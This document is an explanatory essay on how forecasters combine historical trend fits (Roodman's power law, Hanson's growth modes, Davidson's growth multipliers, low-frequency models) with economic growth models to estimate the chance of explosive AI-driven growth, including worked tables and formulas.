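# Combining trend extrapolation and growth models into one forecast of AI-driven economic growth

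## The forecasting problem and the two kinds of evidence

Forecasts of AI-driven economic growth estimate how fast the world economy will grow once artificial intelligence does much of the work that people do now. Forecasters draw on two kinds of evidence. Some fit a curve to past output and extend it. Others write equations for how an economy produces output and work out what happens when machines can replace labour. The two approaches can give answers that differ tenfold, and forecasters have no settled way to combine them.

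Most of this literature forecasts gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. As Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, GWP equals world population multiplied by average income, so growth in either one raises it.

### Two records of growth

The shorter record covers the richest economies since about 1870. Income per head in the United States, which economists usually take to represent the technological frontier, has grown about 2% a year over that time, enough to multiply it almost twentyfold. This steadiness is surprising because electric power, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without visibly changing the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops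 than people had in the 1970s but are plainly not 100 million times more productive. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, a 2026 post on the blog Conversable Economist, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

The longer record goes back to the beginnings of farming. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies a series for GWP that begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on about $400 a year each) and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. GWP doubled about fifteen and a half times over that period, an average of once every 775 years. Ten thousand years ago a doubling took around 3,000 years, according to Davidson's figures, while the latest took 19. Yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 CE and 3% shortly after 1900.

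The two records conflict mostly because they start at different dates. One measures income per head and the other total output, but *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) finds that growth in income per head also sped up over the long run in the United States, England and France. Extending the last 150 years gives growth in frontier income per head of about 2% a year until 2100, with GWP growing slightly faster as population grows and poorer countries catch up. Extending the last 10,000 years gives another tenfold rise in the growth rate, from 3% to 30%, within a few decades.

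Extending either trend into the future is risky. Historians' estimates for the distant past are so imprecise that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, in which case it rose once around the Industrial Revolution instead of accelerating steadily. The modern record is much better measured but short. Growth also seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE before picking up again, so Davidson does not think that 120 years of steady growth can rule out another rise in the growth rate.

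### Growth rates, doubling times and the 30% threshold

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. When the rate stays fixed, growth is exponential and output doubles at equal intervals. At a yearly rate *g* the interval is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Small differences in the rate become very large differences in size:

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after 30 years (today = 1) |
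|---|---|---|
| 2% (income per head at the frontier) | 35 years | 1.8 |
| 3% (GWP since 1900, roughly) | 23 years | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 2,600 |

Growth is super-exponential when the yearly rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman writes the growth rate as *g* = *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and growth is super-exponential. When *B* = 1, for example, doubling the economy also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. A super-exponential curve of this form therefore reaches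 infinity at a definite date, which no real economy can do.

Most of this literature defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present pace. Davidson illustrates the speedup with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) excludes rebounds by requiring GWP in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 50 and output recovered to 70 the next year, the economy would have grown 40% but would still be below its earlier peak.

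The threshold for explosive growth is a convention, and much of the current debate is about growth rates below it. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects forecasts from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. An economy growing that fast would double every five to seven years, but its growth would still not count as explosive. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period.

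### Trend fits and growth models

A trend fit is a forecast made by fitting a curve or a statistical process to past output and extending it. It doesn't require an explanation of why output grew. A growth model is a forecast from equations for how capital (machines, buildings, equipment), labour and ideas produce output, and for how the economy produces those inputs. The forecaster can change the assumptions in the equations, even to ones that have never held, and see how growth changes.

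Economists call an input accumulable if it grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy invests in more of them, but labour in rich countries is not, because families there have not had more children as they got richer. AI that could do any worker's job would make labour something that investment can buy. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if labour becomes accumulable in this way.

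That prediction is conditional. Turning it into a forecast also requires estimating how likely the condition is and how far to trust the equations once it holds. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, well below the near-certainty one might infer from the models alone. They are cautious partly because the prediction takes the models outside the range in which anyone has tested them against data.

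Experts who agreed about the pace of AI progress would still disagree about economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and yearly growth of 2.5%. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts raised their forecast only to around 4%. Most of the disagreement among experts came from their beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from their beliefs about how soon it would arrive. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even with an incentive to find common ground,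 and suggests their different starting beliefs as a possible reason.

Many forecasters call trend fits the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases, and growth models the inside view, which means predicting from an account of how the particular case works. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because people who treat their problem as unique neglect the statistics of the past. For example, someone planning a textbook does better to look up how long other textbooks took than to rely on adding up time estimates for each chapter.

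Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, argues that an outside view works best when the comparison cases share a causal structure with the case at hand, and an inside view works best when the forecaster understands that structure well and few cases resemble it. His example is the speed of a single computer processor. Decades of steady increases suggested that speeds would keep rising, but heat and energy use stopped the rise in 2004, for physical reasons that engineers could explain. Growth after full automation fits neither condition well, because nobody has seen a comparable case and economists dispute the mechanism.

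Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains instead that the terms "outside view" and "inside view" no longer have a definite meaning. He argues that the outside view was originally reference class forecasting, which means finding a set of similar past cases and counting how often the event happened. He lists, from his memory of hundreds of conversations, what people now call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His list for the inside view is just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both. He guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class at all, while the rest benefit from the reputation that reference class forecasting earned.

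The complaint applies to growth forecasting in particular. A curve fitted to 10,000 years of GWP is treated as an outside view, but the forecaster has chosen to use that record instead of just the last 150 years, usually with an argument for the choice. Kokotajlo lists a trend backed by such an argument as an inside view. "Trend fit" and "growth model" are narrower terms, so a reader can tell from them what the forecaster did.

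### From several forecasts to one

A careful growth forecast is usually a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of growth rates. The extremes of the distribution matter most. In a survey of experts that Davidson examined, the mean forecast for growth in world income per head up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 1.1 points. A bell curve with those numbers gives explosive growth far less than a 1% chance, but that figure comes largely from the shape of the curve. The experts had only judged it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%, and nobody asked them about less likely outcomes. Davidson notes that their answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, though he doubts that they meant it.

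Someone who only wants to understand the subject can keep several distributions side by side, but someone who has to act usually cannot. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker that published Davidson's and Roodman's work, wanted to know how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI relative to its other causes, and it had to set one budget before anyone could know which forecast was right. Following a single forecast would not avoid the problem of combining them, because it gives the others no weight.

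A toy case with invented numbers shows the basic operation. Each forecast that goes into a combination is a component forecast, and its weight is its share of the influence; the weights sum to one. Suppose that a trend fit and a growth model each give a distribution for the highest yearly growth of GWP before 2100:

| Highest yearly growth | Trend fit | Growth model | Combined, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Combined, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
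|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
| 5% to 30% | 4% | 30% | 9.2% | 17% |
| Above 30% | 1% | 30% | 6.8% | 15.5% |

With a weight of 0.8 on trend extrapolation and 0.2 on the growth model, the combined probability of explosive growth is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. The growth model contributes 6 of those 6.8 percentage points. When one component's probability is near zero, the combined probability is close to the other component's probability multiplied by its weight, so the choice of weight largely determines the result.

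The calculation averages probabilities, and averaging growth rates instead would be a mistake. Suppose the trend fit and the growth model gave certain forecasts of 3% and 30% annual growth. With the same weights of 80% and 20%, the average rate is 8.4%, which is impossible under either forecast. At that rate, the economy would be five times larger after 20 years. The weighted average of the two outcomes is an economy about 39 times larger, and nearly all of that comes from the 20% chance of 30% growth.

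Every combination involves three choices: which forecasts go in, by what rule the forecaster merges them, and with what weights.

Much of the effect of choosing which forecasts to combine goes unnoticed, because leaving a forecast out gives it a weight of zero. Muehlhauser describes how arguments over the right comparison turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class of past cases. He proposes using several classes and weighting them by relevance. The combination could also include forecasts that are neither trend fits nor growth models. One example is Davidson's "ignorance story", in which growth has risen greatly before for reasons that nobody fully understands, and so might rise again.

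The toy case uses the linear pool, which is the weighted average of the components' probabilities. The main alternative, the logarithmic pool, takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds. For the yes-or-no question of whether growth will pass 30%, with the same inputs and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the logarithmic pool gives 2.1% and the linear pool gives 6.8%.

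Weights can come from data or from judgement. Bayesian model averaging takes them from data. Each model's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the observations. Past accuracy is a doubtful guide if AI causes a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Judgement can allow for a break that has not happened yet. Davidson, going by the historical data alone, would lean on the 150-year record for the near future and shift weight towards the 10,000-year record as the horizon lengthens. But Kokotajlo objects to this kind of procedure, in which people gather some outside views and some inside views and weight them by intuition. People usually cite forecasting tournaments to support the procedure, but he denies that the tournaments do so.

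## Choosing the historical trend

Forecasters have to choose a historical trend before they can give it a weight. The literature contains at least four, which differ in how far back their data go and in whether the growth rate stays near a fixed average, rises with the size of the economy, jumps from one level to another, or changes by amounts sampled from history. The median date of explosive growth is in the 2040s under one of these trends and in the 2090s under another, while under a third, explosive growth has practically no chance of happening.

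### Growth around a fixed average

Economists who project income to 2100 usually start the record in 1900 or later. One of their methods, low-frequency forecasting, filters out business cycles and other short swings so that only movements lasting decades remain. Davidson examines two such models. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) extend a single series, world income per head since 1900. Müller, Stock and Watson model many countries together, so their forecast can include poor countries catching up with rich ones. Both write growth in period *t* as

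*g*(*t*) = μ + *u*(*t*)

where μ is a constant and *u* is a disturbance that averages zero over the long run. The disturbance can persist, so one slow decade may follow another, but growth always drifts back towards μ.

Both models put average growth up to 2100 at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Growth of 30% is then (30 − 2) / 1 = 28 standard deviations above the mean, or "more than 25" in Davidson's words. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is practically zero. The mean and standard deviation come from the data, but the near-zero probability comes from the equation, which has no term that would let growth rise as the economy expands. Fitting it to a series in which growth doubled every century would still give a constant μ, probably close to the average of the series. Explosive growth could occur only if the true μ were enormous and *u* had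 happened to cancel it since 1900.

The figure of 25 standard deviations also compares a threshold for a single year, 30% growth, with a distribution of average growth over 80 years. An economy that grew 2% a year for 75 years and then 30% a year for five would average only 3.6%, about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. The equation still excludes that path, because *u* stays close to zero, but a distribution of 80-year averages cannot show how likely a late burst of growth is.

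Davidson thinks a low-frequency model could include a parameter that lets growth speed up or slow down as the economy gets larger. He guesses that, using data since 1900, such a model would forecast slowing growth, with a small probability of slight acceleration. Explosive growth would then be unlikely but not ruled out in advance.

Christensen and his co-authors also ran the expert survey described earlier. They asked experts nominated by a panel of peers for a median and four other percentiles, averaged the answers at each percentile after trimming the extremes, and fitted a bell curve. The curve has a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12%, which again puts explosive growth about 25 standard deviations above the mean. However, the experts could allow for a break in the trend, and Davidson calls their answers the most compelling evidence against explosive growth from this side.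 He also gives reasons for discounting them. The survey showed the experts growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and mentioned neither the earlier acceleration nor AI. On average, they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it.

### A power law through 12,000 years

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits the super-exponential relation *g* = *s* × *y*^*B* to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He adds a constant rate of decay and a stream of random shocks, using mathematics from option pricing. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Because the shocks are random, the fitted model gives a probability distribution for GWP at each date.

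Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He also shows that a similar model can end in collapse if growth destroys natural resources.

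Output would become infinite in 2047, and growth would pass 30% some years earlier. Davidson ran the fitted model to find out when, and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Elsewhere in the same report he gives 2044, with a range from 2033 to 2063. Separate random simulations would produce a difference of that size.

The model's errors are serially correlated, meaning that errors in the same direction tend to follow one another. Roodman refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given date, and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted distribution. Gross world product was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 were low, and Davidson places them between the 20th and 30th percentiles. The model assumes that shocks are independent, in which case high and low errors would be mixed together.

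Serial correlation matters for the forecast because the power law predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, without using its recent growth rate. With GWP in billions of dollars, the fitted equation predicts 2020 growth of about 0.00015 × 73,600^0.55, or 7%. That is about twice the average rate between 2000 and 2019, so the forecast starts with a jump in growth that had not occurred.

The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman ended the data in 2000, the median year of infinite output was 2031. With data through 2019, it was 2047. He put the paper online again in May 2026 with its 2020 text, so its data still end in 2019. If GWP has grown about 3% a year since then, the same parameters would now give a date of about 2051. Davidson's explanation is that around 1880 people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which ended the feedback from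 output to population that had driven the earlier acceleration.

Roodman's model also fits well only for total output. When he fitted it to world population, the median projected year of infinite population moved to 2175. When he fitted it to income per head, the median simulation reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

### How good the ancient figures are

Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so Roodman estimates it from population and income per head. For population he relies mostly on estimates that McEvedy and Jones published in 1978. For income per head he uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. He assumes bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE, and between these dates he assumes that income per head moved in step with population. This assumption can give the wrong direction of change. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after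 the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Published population estimates seldom differ by more than 30%, but scholars have long copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Roodman takes error margins from a database built for climate research: 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gives the oldest observations a third as much weight as modern ones. As a further check, he lowers every figure by its margin, which moves the median year of infinity from 2047 to 2050, and then raises every figure by its margin, which moves it to 2043. This check covers only the case where all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. If some were too high and others too low, the shape of the curve could change.

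A test by Davidson suggests that the choice of data period could change the estimate of *B* a lot. Using only data from 10,000 BCE to 1600 CE, he estimated *B* at 0.18. When he started in 5000 BCE instead, which drops a single observation, the estimate rose to 0.50. Using only data from 1800 onwards, he got 0.03, meaning that a doubling of output raises the growth rate by just 2%, say from 3% to 3.06%.

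These results are compatible with the single rise in growth described earlier, which Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay dates to between about 1500 and 1900. Garfinkel found very little evidence of smooth acceleration before the industrial era and considers the early data highly unreliable. If he is right, most of the acceleration in the 12,000-year trend comes from that single rise.

Some evidence for gradual acceleration doesn't depend on the GWP series. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that other causes may explain part of the ranking. Eurasia, for instance, had more plants and animals suited to farming than Australia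 did.

### Growth in jumps

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) models the past two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, or growth modes. In his equation, world output is a sum of exponential terms, each with its own fixed growth rate. Terms that grow faster start smaller, so each new term has little effect on total output until it catches up with the others. It then outgrows them and largely determines how fast the whole economy grows. The successive terms match the rise of toolmaking, farming and industry. Roodman points out the odd implication that the growth behind modern industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, on a scale too small to measure.

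Hanson then uses the past modes to predict the next one. If the next jump is about as large, in relative terms, as earlier ones, it will probably come by 2100, and world output will then double every two weeks or less. In his preferred fit, the present mode settles at a doubling time of about six years, so the forecast implies a further speedup of about 150 times. Forecasts that describe the same history as a series of "phase transitions" also use the length of past phases and the size of past jumps to predict when the next transition will come and how large it will be.

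The main weakness is that toolmaking, farming and industry give only two jumps. Even if jump sizes followed a bell curve, a 90% prediction interval from two observations would extend almost eight sample standard deviations on either side of the average, compared with less than two for 30 observations. The number of jumps is uncertain too, because some of Hanson's fits have two jumps around the industrial revolution. Farming and industry may also have arisen from quite different causes, although the word "phase" suggests one process that repeats.

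Davidson thinks people who accept Hanson's history should treat the predicted date as highly uncertain. He adds that they can't rule out explosive growth without explaining why jumps happened before but won't happen again.

Hanson's equation also implies that output data would give almost no warning of a new growth mode. Suppose a new mode made up a thousandth of GWP and doubled every two weeks. It would overtake the rest of the economy after ten doublings, or 20 weeks. If growth works this way, steady GWP growth up to now is weak evidence about whether a new mode is coming.

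### Sampling from past changes in growth

Davidson built the growth-multiplier model to correct two faults in the power law: it ignores serial correlation, and it does not treat recent data as more relevant than ancient data. The model works as follows:

1. Divide the GWP record into periods during which output grew by the same factor, *r*, and calculate average yearly growth in each.
2. Divide each period's growth rate by that of the period before. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the growth multiplier is 1.5.
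3. Draw one multiplier at random, with older ones less likely to come up.
4. Multiply the latest growth rate by the number drawn. The result is the growth rate for the next period, and it determines how long output takes to grow by another factor of *r*.
5. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and repeat.

Many such runs together give a probability distribution for the date when growth first passes 30%. The run below uses *r* = 2, starts in 2019 with growth of 4%, and draws from a list of multipliers that Davidson made up as an illustration (2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5).

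| Multiplier drawn | Yearly growth | Years for output to double | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% | 11.9 | 2031 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 23.4 | 2054 |
| 2 | 6% | 11.9 | 2066 |
| 2 | 12% | 6.1 | 2072 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 4.2 | 2077 |
| 2 | 36% | explosive growth | |

The one low draw takes up 23 of the 58 years. A few low draws near the start can delay explosive growth by a century or more, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

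With Davidson's preferred settings, the median date for explosive growth is 2093. The model gives a 10% chance by 2036, 70% by 2200 and about 15% that it never happens. The median is 50 years later than the power law's, mostly because the model starts from the world's actual growth rate. Davidson thinks this correction goes too far. In his model a slow period lowers growth in every later period, but he would expect some return to the long-run trend. He suggests a compromise in which each shock carries over only partly into the next period, but he hasn't built it.

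The second correction gives older data less weight. With a discount rate of 0.9, an observation loses a tenth of its weight for each halving of GWP going back in time. The median dates in the table are Davidson's, but the weights are calculated from his rule because the ones he prints for the two steepest discounts do not match it.

| Discount rate | Weight of 1940 data (2000 = 100%) | Weight of 1820 data | Weight of 3000 BCE data | Median date, *r* = 1.6 | Median date, *r* = 2 |
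|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 (preferred, with *r* = 1.6) | 73% | 53% | 23% | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 2130 | 2090 |
| 0.75 | 42% | 18% | 2% | 2173 | 2100 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 0.7% | 2274 | 2105 |

Davidson considers discount rates of 0.8 and below unreasonable for a long-range forecast, because they let the last 50 years dominate. Low-frequency models go much further and give no weight to anything before 1900. The disagreement over the discount rate is therefore another form of the disagreement over which record to use. The choice of *r*, which Davidson calls fairly arbitrary, also matters more as the discount gets steeper, and at a discount rate of 0.7 it moves the median by 169 years.

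Davidson also tried leaving out early data altogether. These are the median dates for explosive growth with different starting points:

| First observation | Power law | Growth multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

He warns that the power law fits poorly when the data start in 1300 or later, so those dates could easily move by decades. The growth-multiplier dates hardly change until the data start after 1300, so the quality of the ancient figures matters little for that model. Most of the effect of changing the start date comes from including or excluding the centuries around the industrial revolution.

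A less visible choice, measuring each change in growth as a ratio rather than a difference, has a larger effect. Davidson notes that using differences would delay explosive growth considerably. Since 10,000 BCE, GWP has doubled about 15 times while yearly growth has risen from almost nothing to 3.7%. By a rough calculation, growth has increased by about 40% per doubling in ratio terms, and at that pace it would reach 30% after six more doublings. In difference terms, it has gained about a quarter of a percentage point per doubling and would take more than a hundred doublings to reach 30%. Davidson chose ratios by analogy with the power law, in which growth rises by a fixed proportion with each doubling, so his model is not an independent check on that part of the power law.

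### Grounds for preferring one trend

A close fit is weak evidence for the power law. One of Roodman's graphs shows 12,000 years of GWP lying along a straight line, but he spaces the years by their distance from 2047, a date that comes from the fit itself. On those axes the industrial revolution looks like a small deviation. The power law's prediction of explosive growth "eventually" is also weak evidence, because it will predict this for any series in which growth has risen on average, and nobody disputes that growth was slower in the distant past.

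Growth has never been near 30%, but that does not show that it can't reach that rate. Davidson points out that the same argument in 1750, when growth had never passed 0.3%, would have ruled out 3%. However, the earlier tenfold rise does not show that growth will rise tenfold again.

Past accuracy is a better guide for short forecasts than for long ones. For forecasts of 10 or 20 years, a fixed average growth rate has done better since 1990, because GWP has repeatedly been below the power law's median. There is less evidence for an 80-year forecast, since the period since 1700 contains only four spans of that length. The power law badly underestimated growth in the nineteenth century, and a fixed average estimated from earlier centuries would have predicted even less.

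The strongest reason to extrapolate from a particular historical period is that the process that drove growth then is still operating, or will operate again. If output once raised population, and population raised output in turn, data from before 1880 reflect a mechanism that has since stopped. That justifies starting the trend around 1900 if AI does not replace much human labour. If AI systems could do people's work, more output would again mean more workers, and the older data would become relevant. Davidson chooses his trend this way. If AI becomes a close substitute for labour, he favours projections between the power law and the growth multipliers, though he doubts that any model is reliable in that case. Otherwise he uses the economists' 2%. His choice of trend therefore depends on a forecast about AI that cannot be derived from past output alone.

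## What a growth model adds to the forecast

A growth model lets a forecaster calculate how fast an economy would grow once machines do people's work, which past output cannot show. How much this adds to a trend fit depends on what the model explains. Davidson found that most of the models economists use to project output to 2100 explain only the growth of capital. They use labour projections from other sources, often the United Nations, and assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so long-run growth in income per head equals the rate of technological progress the economist chose. A model that also explains technological progress can add more, because it includes the mechanism that AI would change.

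### The smallest useful model

Suppose that machines do all the work, in research as well as production. Three equations then describe the economy:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a*

d*K*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *A*^φ × *K*^λ

*Y* is output, *K* the stock of machines and *A* the level of technology. The economy invests a fixed share *s* of its output in new machines, which never wear out. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. In the third equation, λ sets how much research increases as the stock of machines grows, φ sets how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and δ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed research effort improves technology by a smaller percentage each year.

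Let *k* be the growth rate of machines and *i* the growth rate of technology. Dividing the second equation by *K* and the third by *A* gives

*k* = *s* × *A* × *K*^(*a*−1) and *i* = δ × *A*^(φ−1) × *K*^λ

These rates change as *A* and *K* grow. The percentage growth rate of *k* is *i* − (1−*a*)*k*, and that of *i* is λ*k* − (1−φ)*i*. So *k* rises when *i*/*k* is above 1−*a*, and *i* rises when *i*/*k* is below λ/(1−φ). Both can rise together only if the first bound is lower than the second, which means

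*a* + λ/(1−φ) > 1

The ratio *i*/*k* always moves towards (1−*a*+λ)/(2−φ), which lies between the two bounds. When the condition holds, both growth rates therefore eventually rise and keep rising. When the sum is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and when it is below 1, growth slows.

A 1% larger stock of machines raises output by *a*% directly and eventually by a further λ/(1−φ)% through better technology. If the two effects total more than 1%, each round of investment raises output enough to fund a proportionally larger next round.

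On the accelerating path, the growth rate rises in proportion to its own square, so output reaches infinity at a finite date. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) gives a short proof of a condition for this kind of blow-up. ChatGPT produced the proof, which corrects a faulty one in a 2019 paper Jones co-wrote. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition from a model in which research uses a share of output instead of the stock of machines.

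If research needs people, *R*^λ replaces *K*^λ in the third equation, where *R* is the number of researchers. If that number grows at a rate *n*, technology growth settles at λ*n*/(1−φ), however rich the economy becomes. With λ/(1−φ) at 0.32 and 4% more researchers every year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology growth fades towards zero. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because they explain technology by research, but long-run growth still depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

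Erdil and Besiroglu take the figure of 0.32 from an estimate for the whole American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). With that figure, *a* must be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Capital's share of income is a rough guide to *a* while people still do much of the work, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put it at 42% for American private business in 2023. Adding 0.32 gives 0.74, too low for acceleration even if machines did all the research. If machines could do every job, doubling all the factories, laboratories and machine workers should double output, which makes *a* equal to 1 and the sum 1.32, high enough for growth to accelerate.

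### How long 30% growth takes to arrive

Meeting the condition does not mean that explosive growth is near. Take λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values that Jones and Tonetti use, so that λ/(1−φ) is one third. Suppose that output is growing 3% a year when machines take over, and that technology and machines already grow in the ratio towards which the model moves them. The growth rate then follows the relation that Roodman fitted to history, *g* = *s* × *y*^*B*, with *B* equal to 0.15 if *a* is 0.9 and 0.2 if *a* is 1. Solving it gives these waiting times:

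| Yearly growth of output | Years after automation, *a* = 0.9 | Years after automation, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 67 |
| 10% | 157 | 117 |
| 20% | 190 | 142 |
| 30% | 202 | 150 |
| Infinite | 227 | 169 |

Going from 3% to 5% growth takes almost half of the wait. A forecaster who accepts the small model and expects full automation in 2040 would still not expect explosive growth by 2100, unless something else speeds it up. With Roodman's historical estimate of *B*, 0.55, growth would rise from 3% to 30% in 55 years.

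A growth model can add to the forecast, for example, a jump in growth at the moment of automation. Trammell and Korinek review models of AI that can do essentially all work and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it without automated production.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of the jump with a model that has no technological progress. Output depends on workers and capital, and investment can buy either more capital or more AI workers. Growth is above 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the investment rate. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an investment rate of 20%, which is ordinary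 for a Western country, is enough. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and the same investment rate gives growth of about 6%. In the small model with *a* = 1, an economy starting from 6% would need another 67 years to reach 30%. However, computing prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices caused by the extra demand.

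Growth can also speed up if the first research that machines take over is in a fast-moving field. The waiting time in the small model is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate, so a sector that grows ten times faster reaches any given multiple of its own rate in a tenth of the time. AI software is one such sector. Erdil and Besiroglu quote estimates that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubles every 9 to 16 months. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive. Better technology in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software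 research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The difference between six years and 150 comes mostly from which sectors the model includes and how fast they are already improving. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the forecast still needs a probability for it.

### Weak links

Both the small model and the digital-worker calculation assume that machines can do every task. Economists' main objection is that some tasks will stay with people and hold back the rest. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

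Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit total output even when other tasks become far more productive. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines did a group of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−*m*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where *m* is the group's share of costs. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so automating it this way would add just under 1% to output. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would add less than 20%.

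Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research develop together, in two versions. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Both versions use the same one-third estimate for λ/(1−φ), so the gap between them comes from how fast new ideas improve machines. Jones and Tonetti regard the versions as extremes and give no probability to either.

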